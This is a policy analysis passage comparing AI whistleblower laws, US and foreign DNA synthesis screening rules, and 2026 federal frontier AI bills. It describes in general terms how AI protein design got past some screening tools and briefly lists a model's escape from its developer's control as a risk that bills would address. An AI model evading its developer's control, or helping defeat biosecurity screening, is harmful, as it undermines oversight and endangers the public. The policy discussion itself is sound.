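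Supporters of AI-specific whistleblower laws want rules that fit the industry. Whistleblower Network News' *New York's Proposed RAISE Act Includes Employee Protections for AI Whistleblowers* (2025) reports that advocates wanted a federal law even while the RAISE Act still included whistleblower protections, which would have covered only certain developers in New York. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) cites clear notice of employees' rights and an internal channel for anonymous reports as practical benefits of the California and Illinois laws.

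New York lacks that channel, which leaves employees unsure where to go. The new office in the Department of Financial Services must accept reports of critical safety incidents from the public, but, as in California, a failed test alone does not count as one. An employee could still write to the office as a public body under section 740, but the RAISE Act has no rules for how the office should handle the letter.

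A narrow special law can also make matters worse, because someone outside the safety team might read a notice about "covered employees" and assume that nobody else is protected. That would be wrong in Illinois, where Section 20 expressly preserves the general law.

Wiener defended SB 53 as a "very bold new step" because it protected reports of unsafe practices that might be legal. The Public Press replied that aviation, motor vehicle and railroad laws had protected such reports for years and also covered contractors. Each of those laws applies to a single industry, however, so they are evidence against drafting a law narrowly, but not against writing one for a single industry.

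Protection would vary by jurisdiction for an evaluator, a server engineer and a contracted tester who all know that a model failed a biological test. In New York, the law would protect the evaluator and the engineer if they reported the danger before release, and would also protect the tester if the developer had hired them directly as an individual. In Illinois, the evaluator and the engineer would need only a good-faith belief to be protected when making such a report, but the tester would have to persuade a court that they were really an employee. In the EU, all three would be protected if they reported a likely breach, even if the tester worked for an outside firm. In California, only the evaluator could be confident of protection.

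A broad general law therefore seems the better foundation. It protects people whose job titles legislators did not anticipate, and it covers biological design tools that fall outside the definition of a frontier model. Special rules work best alongside it, covering anonymous channels, restrictive contracts and the safe handling of dangerous biological details. Amending California's section 1102.5 to cover substantial and specific dangers to the public would help more AI workers than slightly widening the definition of a covered employee, and it would also protect people in industries that legislators have not yet considered regulating.

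## 2023 to 2026: screening DNA orders, and whether it can replace rules on models

The laws on frontier AI in California, New York, Illinois and the EU impose duties on AI developers. Other biosecurity rules apply later, when someone orders the synthetic DNA or RNA that turns a design into physical material. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI called for screening these orders. In November 2026 the Trump administration issued a screening policy with real penalties, but it binds only people who take federal research money. Bills that would bind every seller are still before Congress. The heads of the leading AI companies support mandatory screening, which raises the question of whether rules on DNA sellers could replace rules on models.

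### What a supplier checks

A supplier's software compares each order with a database of "sequences of concern", stretches of genetic code linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. If the software flags one, a specialist looks at the match and decides whether to fill the order, ask questions or refuse. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces this practice to a few companies that began screening voluntarily in the early 2000s.

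The supplier also verifies the customer's identity. If the order contains a sequence of concern, the supplier checks whether the customer has a legitimate use for it, as a university vaccine laboratory usually does. Under federal guidance, a supplier that still has doubts should contact the FBI.

Suppliers usually keep records for eight years so that investigators can trace an order. This period matches the time limit for prosecuting someone for illegally possessing a biological agent.

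Benchtop synthesizers complicate screening because they make DNA in the customer's laboratory, where no supplier sees the order. Newer rules therefore require the machine's manufacturer to check the buyer and build screening into the machine.

Screening has weaknesses. Software that looks for known threats may miss an unfamiliar sequence that functions like one of them. A supplier sees only its own orders, so it may not notice that a customer has divided a purchase among several companies. Specialists also spend time on false alarms, and that labor has become a larger share of the cost as DNA has become cheaper.

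### Eighteen months without a clear rule

Federal guidance on screening dates from 2010, but it was voluntary even for scientists with federal grants. Biden's order led to a stricter framework in 2024. Researchers with federal life sciences funding would have to buy from suppliers that followed the framework, although a supplier could qualify by stating that it complied. The requirement was due to start on April 26, 2025. President Trump revoked Biden's order before federal agencies had finished the tests for checking suppliers' claims.

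On May 5, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14292, on the safety of biological research. It gave the White House science office 90 days to revise or replace the screening framework and called for a strategy to cover research without federal funding. In its AI Action Plan, published that July, the administration treated screening as a critical safeguard, according to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*.

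The August deadline passed without a new policy. Researchers told Epstein and colleagues that they were unsure which rules applied. Some thought the government's 2023 guidance was still in force. Others believed that the 2024 framework had replaced the guidance, and that neither applied after Trump withdrew the framework. The administration had called screening a priority, but there was now less written federal screening policy than when it took office.

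### The policy of November 2026

The White House issued the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening on November 5, 2026, 15 months late. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, explains its main requirements. Anyone who receives federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesizers from approved suppliers. Those suppliers must:

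- screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units that make up DNA and RNA
- verify their customers
- report flagged orders
- keep records for at least eight years

The biggest improvement over the 2024 framework is that suppliers can no longer simply attest to their own compliance. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal standards agency, will verify the screening systems and test them with simulated suspicious orders. The health department will publish a list of approved suppliers, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. New benchtop machines must refuse any job that a verified system has not authorized, with limited exceptions for offline use.

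A violation can cost a researcher federal funding for up to five years, and can count against the whole university. The policy also ties compliance to the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the government. That act lets private individuals sue on the government's behalf for a share of the money recovered, and protects employees, contractors and agents from retaliation. A laboratory manager who discovered that a university had falsely certified its DNA purchases could therefore have better protection than a contracted tester at an AI company in California.

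The policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. A startup that designs proteins with AI and pays for the DNA with investors' money could buy from a supplier that does no screening. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that about 25 percent of human pathogen research in the United States has no federal funding. Many suppliers will probably screen every customer rather than run two systems, but one that sells only to privately funded buyers has little reason to pay for screening.

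*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by the journal *Science*, describes other gaps. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that the policy applies to new benchtop machines but not to the many already in use. It encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buybacks but does not require them to. Drew Endy, a Stanford bioengineer, called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but was unsure whether NIST would get the money to do so much work so quickly.

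The requirements do not take full effect until October 2027, and a later president could revise them, as Trump did with Biden's. Only Congress can set a more lasting rule for the whole market.

### Bills that would bind every seller

The main Senate bill is the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (S. 3741). Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, introduced it on January 29, 2026. It would give the Commerce Department a year to write screening rules for any company that makes and sells synthetic DNA or RNA to people in the United States, or that sells them synthesizers.

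S. 3741 addresses several of the weaknesses described above. Suppliers would send information about suspicious orders to a shared system that could, without exposing customers' data, detect a purchase divided among several companies. Auditors would place test orders at random intervals. A supplier that failed would have a grace period to fix the problem. After that, a court could order it to pay up to $750,000, or $500,000 if the supplier was an individual. Universities with a good record could get faster reviews, and the department would have to update its rules at least every two years.

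The bill does not say how long suppliers must keep records, although the department could probably set a period by regulation. Its language on resellers applies to equipment but does not clearly apply to DNA. It would not cover an American company that sold only to foreign customers. The bill also has no whistleblower section, so an employee who saw a supplier skipping its checks would have to rely on general law.

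A bipartisan House bill, H.R. 10197, also aims to make DNA synthesis more secure. PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026) shows that the sponsors introduced the bill on August 31, 2026, and that it went to the Energy and Commerce Committee. NTI wants Congress to combine it with S. 3741 and pass the result early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. The sponsors would have to reintroduce their bills.

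The U.S. House of Representatives' *Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* (2026), H.R. 3029, has advanced further than the other bills but would do the least. Representatives Andrea Salinas, an Oregon Democrat, and Rich McCormick, a Georgia Republican, sponsored it, and the House passed it and sent it to the Senate in July 2026. It would have NIST develop technical standards, but suppliers would not have to follow them. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 3029, the Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* presents this as an advantage, describing the bill as a way to strengthen biosecurity "without regulation".

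Neither S. 3741 nor H.R. 3029 places any duty on AI developers.

State legislators have also proposed screening bills. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) lists one by Assembly member Marc Berman in California and one by Alex Bores in New York. Bores also sponsored the RAISE Act, and he did not regard screening as a substitute for rules on models.

### What the AI companies asked for

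On June 3, 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind joined scientists, former officials and executives of DNA companies in an open letter, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The letter asked legislators to require screening of orders for synthetic DNA and RNA and of orders for the equipment that makes them. NSCEB (2026), a commission that advises Congress on biotechnology, counted 69 signatories. Two think tanks, the Foundation for American Innovation and the Institute for Progress, organized the letter, according to Quartz (2026).

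The signatories wrote in their letter that they saw "a real possibility" that the knowledge barriers to biological weapons would erode. Senator Jon Ossoff quoted this passage in his own letter to the White House science adviser (Office of Senator Ossoff (2026)). The signatories also said they had "a wide range of views" on AI policy, which helps explain how so many people could sign. But because their views varied, their letter doesn't show whether they also wanted rules on models.

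OpenAI went further on September 15. Reuters' *OpenAI soutient les projets de loi présentés au Congrès américain concernant l'IA* (2026) reports that the company endorsed three bills that it believed would help stop AI from accelerating the threat of biological weapons and synthetic viruses:

- the Web of Biological Data Act (H.R. 9307 and S. 4770)
- the AI-Ready Bio-Data Standards Act (H.R. 7907 and S. 4069)
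- the SCALE Biology Act (H.R. 8981)

The bill numbers come from an NSCEB newsletter (2026) that promotes the bills as support for both discovery and responsibility. The first two deal with biological data, and better data could help legitimate scientists as much as it helps security. Reuters did not report an endorsement of S. 3741, the bill closest to what Altman had asked for in June.

OpenAI also supported a provision of the FRONTIER Act that would require leading AI companies to have independent assessors examine the safety of their models. Of the measures OpenAI endorsed that day, only this one clearly places a duty on AI developers.

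### Britain, the EU and New Zealand

The United States is not alone in moving slowly from advice to law. The table draws on Mehta and Hopkins for the foreign rules.

| | Who would have to screen | Penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal policy | Suppliers that want to sell to federally funded researchers | Researchers can lose funding for up to five years | Issued November 2026; full effect in October 2027 |
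| S. 3741 | Companies that make and sell DNA, RNA or synthesizers to people in the United States | Up to $750,000 | Pending |
| United Kingdom | No one; the guidance is voluntary | None | In place since October 2024 |
| EU Biotech Act | All businesses that make or sell synthetic DNA or RNA in the EU | Up to 5 percent of worldwide annual revenue | Proposed December 2025; adoption expected in 2027 |
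| New Zealand's Gene Technology Bill | Private suppliers | Offenses for breaking the rules | Stalled over its provisions on genetically modified organisms |

The EU proposal would be the toughest of these for a large supplier. A company with $200 million in annual revenue could face a penalty of $10 million, more than 13 times the maximum under S. 3741.

### The case for acting on the order

Supporters regard the DNA order as the best place to intervene because nearly everything before it is information, which is easy to copy and hard to control. In 2024 Zoe Lofgren and Anna Eshoo made a similar argument against SB 1047 when they asked for federal rules on the physical tools needed to make a weapon. Eshoo had already introduced a federal screening bill with Senator Ed Markey in July 2023. Mehta and Hopkins cite a review by Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder, that compared synthesis screening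 with more than 200 other physical chokepoints and concluded that Sentinel Bio should invest more in screening.

Screening also works whether the attacker used a downloaded model without filters, a biological design tool that SB 53 does not cover, or no AI at all. The case for screening therefore depends less on the disputed evidence about uplift.

A screening law would also spare model developers, because it would not delay a model's release. A student asking a chatbot about viruses would notice no difference. The cost would fall on suppliers and their customers, but *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) cites British and European studies suggesting that the benefits could outweigh it.

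An American law could also affect suppliers abroad. Buyers in the United States account for about 30 to 40 percent of the world market for synthetic DNA, and foreign suppliers would have to screen orders to sell to them. Mehta and Hopkins think American rules could plausibly reduce the risk from around half of all orders worldwide. That estimate depends on foreign suppliers screening all their customers, but they might screen only their American orders.

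### Evasion and suppliers abroad

In the most worrying test of screening, from 2024, researchers at MIT, including the biologist Kevin Esvelt, ordered material related to the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 shipped it. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, replied that the study was misleading because the suppliers knew of the customers' links to prominent MIT laboratories and had screened the orders correctly. Zakaria and colleagues, however, describe the customer as a fictitious organization with no laboratory.

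Even if the industry's account is right, the result is troubling because it suggests that a respectable affiliation can get a risky order through screening. It does not show how the same suppliers would treat an unknown customer, or how they would perform under the 2026 policy, with its verified software and surprise tests.

AI can also weaken screening. In October 2025 a team that included Microsoft and several DNA companies showed that AI protein design could get past some screening tools. The team then wrote a software patch that caught all but 3 percent of the dangerous sequences in a second attempt, according to Epstein and colleagues. Zakaria and colleagues report that later tests of updated tools gave uneven results. The Scientist's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* argues that a mandate will not be enough unless the technology also improves.

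Foreign suppliers are a harder problem for Congress. Zakaria and colleagues cite a survey that found public evidence of screening at only 69 of more than 700 suppliers worldwide. Others may screen without advertising it, so the true number is probably higher.

*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out Sentinel Bio's goals for 2030. More than 80 percent of companies should screen both orders and customers, and 90 percent of suppliers should recognize dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If 80 percent of companies screened and 90 percent of those succeeded, a buyer who chose a company at random would meet effective screening 72 percent of the time, but a buyer who knew which companies did not screen could avoid it by ordering from one of them. Monrad and colleagues therefore also want policies that make it hard for bad actors to identify the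 weak suppliers.

Screening cannot stop weapons that can be made without ordering synthetic DNA. Gronvall noted that scientists can alter DNA in many ways without making it from scratch, and called screening one tool among many. She would spend more on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would also help in a natural pandemic. Epstein and colleagues describe a more skeptical group that considers screening requirements largely performative because research institutions already oversee their own scientists. That argument is reasonable for universities, but it doesn't apply to private buyers who have no institution overseeing them.

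### Whether AI companies are shifting the burden

A critic could also object that AI executives are asking another industry to deal with a problem they helped cause. A screening law would cost OpenAI almost nothing, and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), writing in *Fortune*, described the June letter as a request for safeguards against a threat that the signatories' "own technology has helped create".

But some of the companies that would pay for screening want the law. Executives at DNA suppliers signed the letter, and NTI reports that major American suppliers have endorsed legislation that covers the whole market. Careful suppliers currently lose business to rivals that save money by skipping the checks. Large suppliers may also want the law because smaller competitors would find compliance harder to afford. Mehta and Hopkins suggest that clear public standards and a competitive market in screening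 services would reduce that disadvantage.

OpenAI has also asked for rules on itself. Five days before it endorsed the biosecurity bills, it called for mandatory national requirements for testing, independent assessment, incident reporting and evaluation before release, according to *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026). This makes it hard to argue that the company is offering screening as a replacement for rules on models. Still, OpenAI risks little by supporting rules that Congress has not passed, and it had opposed SB 1047 about a week before California's legislature passed it.

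### How well the two measures work together

The usual reply is that a government should have both DNA screening and rules on models. Zakaria and colleagues compare biosecurity to stacked slices of Swiss cheese, where each layer has holes but the next covers some of them. Their layers include governance of AI design and DNA screening.

How much a second layer adds depends on whether it stops the attackers who get past the first. Suppose a model's safeguards stop 80 percent of would-be attackers and screening stops 90 percent. If the two fail independently, only 2 percent get past both, compared with 10 percent for screening alone. But if everyone who can defeat the screening can also defeat the model's safeguards, 10 percent still get through and the safeguards add nothing. These percentages are invented, but they show why the reply needs testing.

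The two measures probably reinforce each other against a novice, because someone who needs a chatbot to plan the work may also have trouble giving a supplier a convincing reason for the order. They are likely to overlap more for a trained scientist with a real laboratory, whose credentials could help with both an AI company's identity check and a DNA supplier's.

Each measure also covers cases the other cannot. Screening is the better defense against someone using a downloaded model, while safeguards on a model may help when the attacker doesn't need to order DNA or buys it from a careless supplier abroad. Neither helps much against a skilled person who has a downloaded model and a synthesizer that predates the new rules.

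The argument for doing both is therefore sound, but it supports some rules on models more than others. If screening worked well, withholding a useful model would prevent fewer attacks, which would weaken the case for a ban on release like SB 1047's. The case for making developers test their models and report the results would remain strong, partly because DNA suppliers need that information. If Congress could pass only one measure soon, S. 3741 would be a sensible choice because it addresses risks that exist with or without AI, and many of the companies it would regulate are willing to comply.

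Screening would work better with help from AI developers. NTI wants NIST to test screening systems against AI-designed sequences. A developer may be the first to learn that a new model can design sequences those systems miss, but S. 3741 would not require it to tell anyone. Unless another law did, DNA suppliers might have to depend on an employee willing to report the problem.

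## 2026: whistleblower and biosecurity rules in the frontier AI bills before Congress

Unlike the bills on DNA orders, other federal proposals of 2026 would place duties on AI developers, and these proposals changed considerably in six months. The first, a June draft, would have set aside state laws on AI development for three years. The three leading bills in December would all let the government block a dangerous model and would leave stronger state laws in force. The June draft also banned retaliation against whistleblowers, but the bill that followed in July did not.

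None of these proposals has become law. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor.

### The June draft protected reports of violations

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft in early June. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office, the draft would have barred AI companies from retaliating against employees or independent contractors who lawfully reported a violation of federal AI law. A worker who won a retaliation claim could get the job back and collect double back pay with interest, damages and legal fees. Tech Policy Press gives the draft partial credit for following good practice, such as requiring only that whistleblowers have a reasonable belief in what they report and keeping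 disputes out of forced arbitration.

The draft lacked protection for reports of dangers that break no law, the main strength of the stand-alone AI Whistleblower Protection Act. An evaluator who found that an unreleased model could help someone make a pathogen would not have been protected for reporting it until the company broke a rule, for example by ignoring its own published safety plan. The omission is odd because Obernolte also sponsors the House version of the stand-alone bill, though he may have expected it to pass separately.

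*A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, described the draft's whistleblower protections as very similar in scope to state protections. But California, New York and Illinois all protect at least some workers who report a danger that breaks no law.

The draft would also have preempted state laws that specifically target AI model development. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), a law firm's analysis, concluded that this could displace three state laws on frontier developers. If the whistleblower section of California's SB 53 had been preempted, safety staff at frontier developers in the state would have lost their right to report dangers that break no law, and gained no federal equivalent. The draft would not have preempted laws of general application, such as New York's section 740, so workers in New York would have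 kept more protection than those in California. A court might, however, have left the California section in force by treating it as an employment rule.

On biological risk, the draft relied on companies with more than $500 million in revenue to set their own danger thresholds and test their models against them. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would license private organizations to check the companies' work. Trahan's office lists court injunctions and fines of up to $1 million a day, but no power to block a dangerous model.

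American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* presents supporters' argument that one national standard for frontier development would help innovation more than a patchwork of state laws. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reports opposition from industry, labor and civil society groups. In Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), a safety group said the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

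Some people worried about those dangers would have accepted the bargain anyway. In *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, an article for the newsletter *Transformer*, Hashim cited Anton Leicht's argument that the bill would have started building federal capacity to govern AI, and that waiting for a better Congress would mean losing time. Hashim doubted that this argument mattered, since House Democrats had signaled strong opposition and Republican leaders were reportedly skeptical.

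### What FRONTIER would require on biological weapons

In July, Obernolte introduced a shorter bill drawn from the draft (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). The bill, H.R. 9925 (Restrepo, *The FRONTIER Act Explained*, 2026), copies much of SB 53, including its casualty and damage thresholds (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

In the clause on biological weapons, though, SB 53 covers "expert-level assistance", while FRONTIER covers "assistance that is not publicly available", which avoids an argument about how expert the help must be. Advice on why a particular experiment failed would probably qualify under FRONTIER, because nobody has published an answer to that exact problem. A company would have a better defense if its model had only combined published papers into one set of instructions.

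FRONTIER defines a frontier model much as SB 53 does, so it would not cover biological design tools, however powerful. The regulator, a new under secretary in the Commerce Department, could raise the computing threshold but not lower it. If better methods let a company use a tenth of the computing power to train a model as dangerous as those the bill covers, Congress would have to amend the law to cover that model. The bill also does not restrict the biological data developers may use for training.

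The duties increase with the size of the company, measured over the previous three years.

| Developer | Revenue | Spending on AI development | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours; obey emergency orders |
| Large | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Also publish and follow a safety plan, and hire an auditor every year |
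| Very large | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Also hire a licensed verifier to judge whether the plan is good enough |

A company counts as large only if it meets both the revenue and the spending test. A laboratory that had spent $3 billion but sold nothing would not count as large. It would need no safety plan, and the bill would not clearly require it to test for biological risk.

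Large companies would set their own thresholds and run their own tests, but the Commerce Department would write minimum requirements for their plans, and a third-party verifier would also have to assess the risk. The verifier is the more important check because it would judge whether a company's rules were adequate as well as whether the company followed them. An auditor in Illinois would judge only whether the company followed its rules.

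The bill's unusual definition of "adequate" requires a company to reduce the danger enough that the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. Suppose a model creates a one in 1,000 chance each year of an attack that would kill 100,000 people. The expected toll is 100 deaths a year. If the same model is likely to save 500 lives a year by speeding up drug research, it passes. It would pass even if a cheap filter could halve the risk, whereas SB 1047's "reasonable care" standard would probably have required the filter. The test also depends on the probability of an attack, which nobody could estimate with any confidence.

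### No protection for employees, and a duty for verifiers

FRONTIER's July text does not prohibit retaliation against whistleblowers. The bill would create a confidential channel for developers and members of the public to report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department. Employees could use the channel, but only to report such incidents, which, as in California and New York, do not include a failed biological test. Commerce would have to review reports from developers but would not be required to review those from the public.

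The bill would improve on SB 53 in one way that matters for biosecurity, by requiring developers to report the theft of a model's weights even if nobody has been hurt.

The bill would also require licensed verifiers, which are outside testing organizations, to refer any imminent catastrophic risk they found to the secretary of commerce within 72 hours. This duty would fall on the organization, however. If a tester thought the danger was imminent and her managers disagreed, the bill would not protect her for going to the government herself.

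Employees who help the verifier are also exposed to retaliation. The company would have to give the verifier access to its personnel on request, so an evaluator might have to answer questions about a test her managers don't want discussed. SB 53, New York's law and the AI Whistleblower Protection Act probably don't cover disclosures to a private verifier. Congress could fix this by treating a statement to a licensed verifier as a protected disclosure.

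### When the government could stop a model

FRONTIER would let the secretary of commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if the model presented an imminent catastrophic risk. The secretary could first issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days, without warning the company if there was no time to do so. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it by making new findings. Violations could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who willfully broke an order could go to prison for up to 10 years.

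An order could restrict a model without banning it. For a biological danger, the secretary could allow a release only with a working filter, or only to certain groups of users, such as approved medical laboratories. But an order would do little about an open model that others had already downloaded, because it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly worked with them.

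Companies also have reason to worry about this power. Except on constitutional grounds, courts could not review a provisional order until a final one was issued, so a mistaken reading of a biological test could keep a product off the market for weeks. The company could ask for a hearing, but the department that issued the order would conduct it.

The bill would also make these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An official who considered the danger serious but not imminent could not use the orders.

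Other members of Congress proposed narrower emergency powers. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes a bill from Representative Ted Lieu that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies. Stanciuc's *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (2026) reports that in September Senator John Kennedy planned his own kill-switch bill, while Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence and Senator Josh Hawley had a separate safety bill. None of these proposals had a scheduled vote.

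### What preemption would do to employees' rights

FRONTIER's July text would stop states from placing new obligations on AI developers concerning outside audits, incident reports and disclosures about catastrophic risk. Unlike the June draft, it sets no end date for this restriction.

The bans on retaliation in California and Illinois would probably survive, because they cover what employees disclose rather than what developers disclose. New York's general labor law would certainly survive, since the bill exempts laws that do not target AI developers. But preemption would leave employees with fewer violations to report. If California could no longer require a company to publish and follow a safety framework, a server engineer could not report a breach of that requirement.

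The engineer might still report a breach of the federal duty, since section 1102.5 also covers federal violations. How much protection employees lost would therefore depend on how closely the federal rules matched the state ones. In Illinois, for example, the general whistleblower act now protects employees who disclose a violation of the state's AI law, but preemption could leave few such violations for it to cover.

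Preemption remained popular in the Senate that autumn. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a negotiators' draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, but also override state AI laws.

ARI (2026), Encode, Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and other advocacy groups wrote to Senate leaders on September 16 to oppose that trade. They wanted binding government standards, mandatory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further. The groups cited "multiple whistleblower accounts" as a reason to act, but they listed whistleblower protections among "other important measures" outside their minimum demands. This made it easier for sponsors to leave out protections for employees.

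### Anthropic's draft, Amodei's plan and the White House accord

Anthropic wrote its own bill, and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarizes the leaked text. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm on the scale set by SB 53, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an escape from its developer's control. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would have to report such a risk within 72 hours of finishing an assessment. Developers could pay the evaluators, provided the fee did not depend on the result. The draft would also preempt some state AI laws.

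Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that Anthropic's draft was much weaker than FRONTIER and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than under existing law. The second criticism also applies to some extent to FRONTIER's July text, because that text limits other federal action. Anthropic had defended its draft as "sensible policies" but soon agreed to revise it, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

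In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for further measures in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026): mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside AI companies and government power to block risky training. He also proposed a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", a term for an industry bending regulation to its own advantage, Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026).

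Heavy duties can favor the largest firms, because a biosecurity team costs a small company a larger share of its revenue. A law can reduce that advantage by exempting smaller companies. FRONTIER's verifier requirement would apply only to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue over three years, so it would burden Anthropic's largest rivals and spare most challengers. A licensing system that covers every advanced model would be more likely to favor large firms, since a newcomer would have to pay for approval before earning anything. Exemptions also carry a risk, because a small company's model can help someone make a pathogen just as well as a large company's.

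The Trump administration has preferred voluntary commitments. AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the president on September 29 ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later.

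The accord could improve safety sooner than any of the bills, but it is not a law. It gives a fired employee no right to sue, gives the government no new power to block a release, and does not specify who pays for the damage from a biological attack. ARI's coalition warned two weeks before the signing that voluntary commitments reach "only as far as tech companies will allow them to".

### The three bills of December

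*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three proposals under discussion in early December. Trahan has revised FRONTIER without Obernolte, though she says they are still talking. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3. The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer of Virginia and Sara Jacobs of California, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican.

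| | FRONTIER, July | FRONTIER, revised | MONITOR | SAFE AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks the developer | Private verifiers | Private verifiers | Private verifiers | Government evaluators inside the company |
| Can the government block a model? | Yes, if the risk is imminent | Yes | Yes; every release of an advanced model needs approval | Yes, if release seems unacceptably dangerous |
| Binding federal safety standards | Minimum requirements for company plans | None | A license for each advanced model | Standards that models must meet |
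| State laws | Overrides them in three areas | Keeps stronger ones | Keeps stronger ones | Keeps stronger ones |

Hashim and colleagues call the change on state law "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". The shift includes Republicans such as Maloy, who says in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) that the bill leaves room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards. In the same document, Jacobs calls the bill "a floor – not a ceiling". California's whistleblower protections for safety staff, and the broader ones in New York and Illinois, would therefore stay in place.

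No new federal whistleblower protection has emerged. Hashim and colleagues describe no ban on retaliation in any of the three bills, and the sponsors of SAFE AI did not mention employees who report dangers when they announced their outline. In a press release carried by Targeted News Service, Schiff promises a "major AI safety package" but opens with the MONITOR Act alone. The stand-alone whistleblower bill remains the main federal proposal for these workers, and Congress could attach it to any of the three bills.

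These accounts also omit specialized biology tools and biological data. Hashim and colleagues describe all three as bills on advanced or frontier models, so they would probably exclude biological design tools, as SB 53 does.

The three bills differ in whom they rely on to manage risk. FRONTIER relies mostly on the company's own plan, with a verifier to question it. Plans are easy to update, which is useful when tests of biological risk go out of date within a year or two. Jacobs objects that "the companies write their own rules". Without a binding standard, a developer could define a dangerous biological capability so narrowly that its model never reached the threshold, and the verifier would have to show that the developer had used poor judgment.

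MONITOR puts the burden on the developer, which has to wait for permission, whereas FRONTIER requires the government to show that a model is dangerous enough to stop. Requiring permission suits biological risk, where the harm could be irreversible, but the regulator would face the same uncertain evidence that developers struggle with now. If it approved only clearly safe models, it could keep useful ones from medical researchers for months. Hashim and colleagues think MONITOR would in effect formalize the Trump administration's current approach to releases.

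SAFE AI would have the government do the testing. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal from November, argues for resident examiners by noting that the Pentagon already stations staff in its contractors' factories to oversee production. It would also have federal agencies publish a scale of AI hazards within six months, modeled partly on the safety levels for biological laboratories, with required safeguards for each level. A shared scale would help evaluators, who now have to base their arguments on each company's own definitions.

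In biology, government evaluators can use classified information about real threats, and developers cannot replace them with friendlier ones. But the government has to recruit scarce experts at government salaries. Schiff's bill relies on private verifiers, and in September *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) called for "truly independent monitors" within AI companies.

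### One failed test under three bills

Suppose that each bill is fully in force, and that a developer large enough to be subject to every duty in the bills tests a new model six weeks before its planned release. With its filters off, the model gives a novice correct, unpublished advice on producing a dangerous pathogen. The managers think the filters are good enough and keep the release date, but the evaluator who ran the test disagrees.

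Under FRONTIER, the company would not have to tell the government about the result immediately. If it had promised in its safety plan to withhold such a model, releasing it would be a violation, and the attorney general could ask a court to enforce the plan. If it had promised only to consider more safeguards, it could probably release the model.

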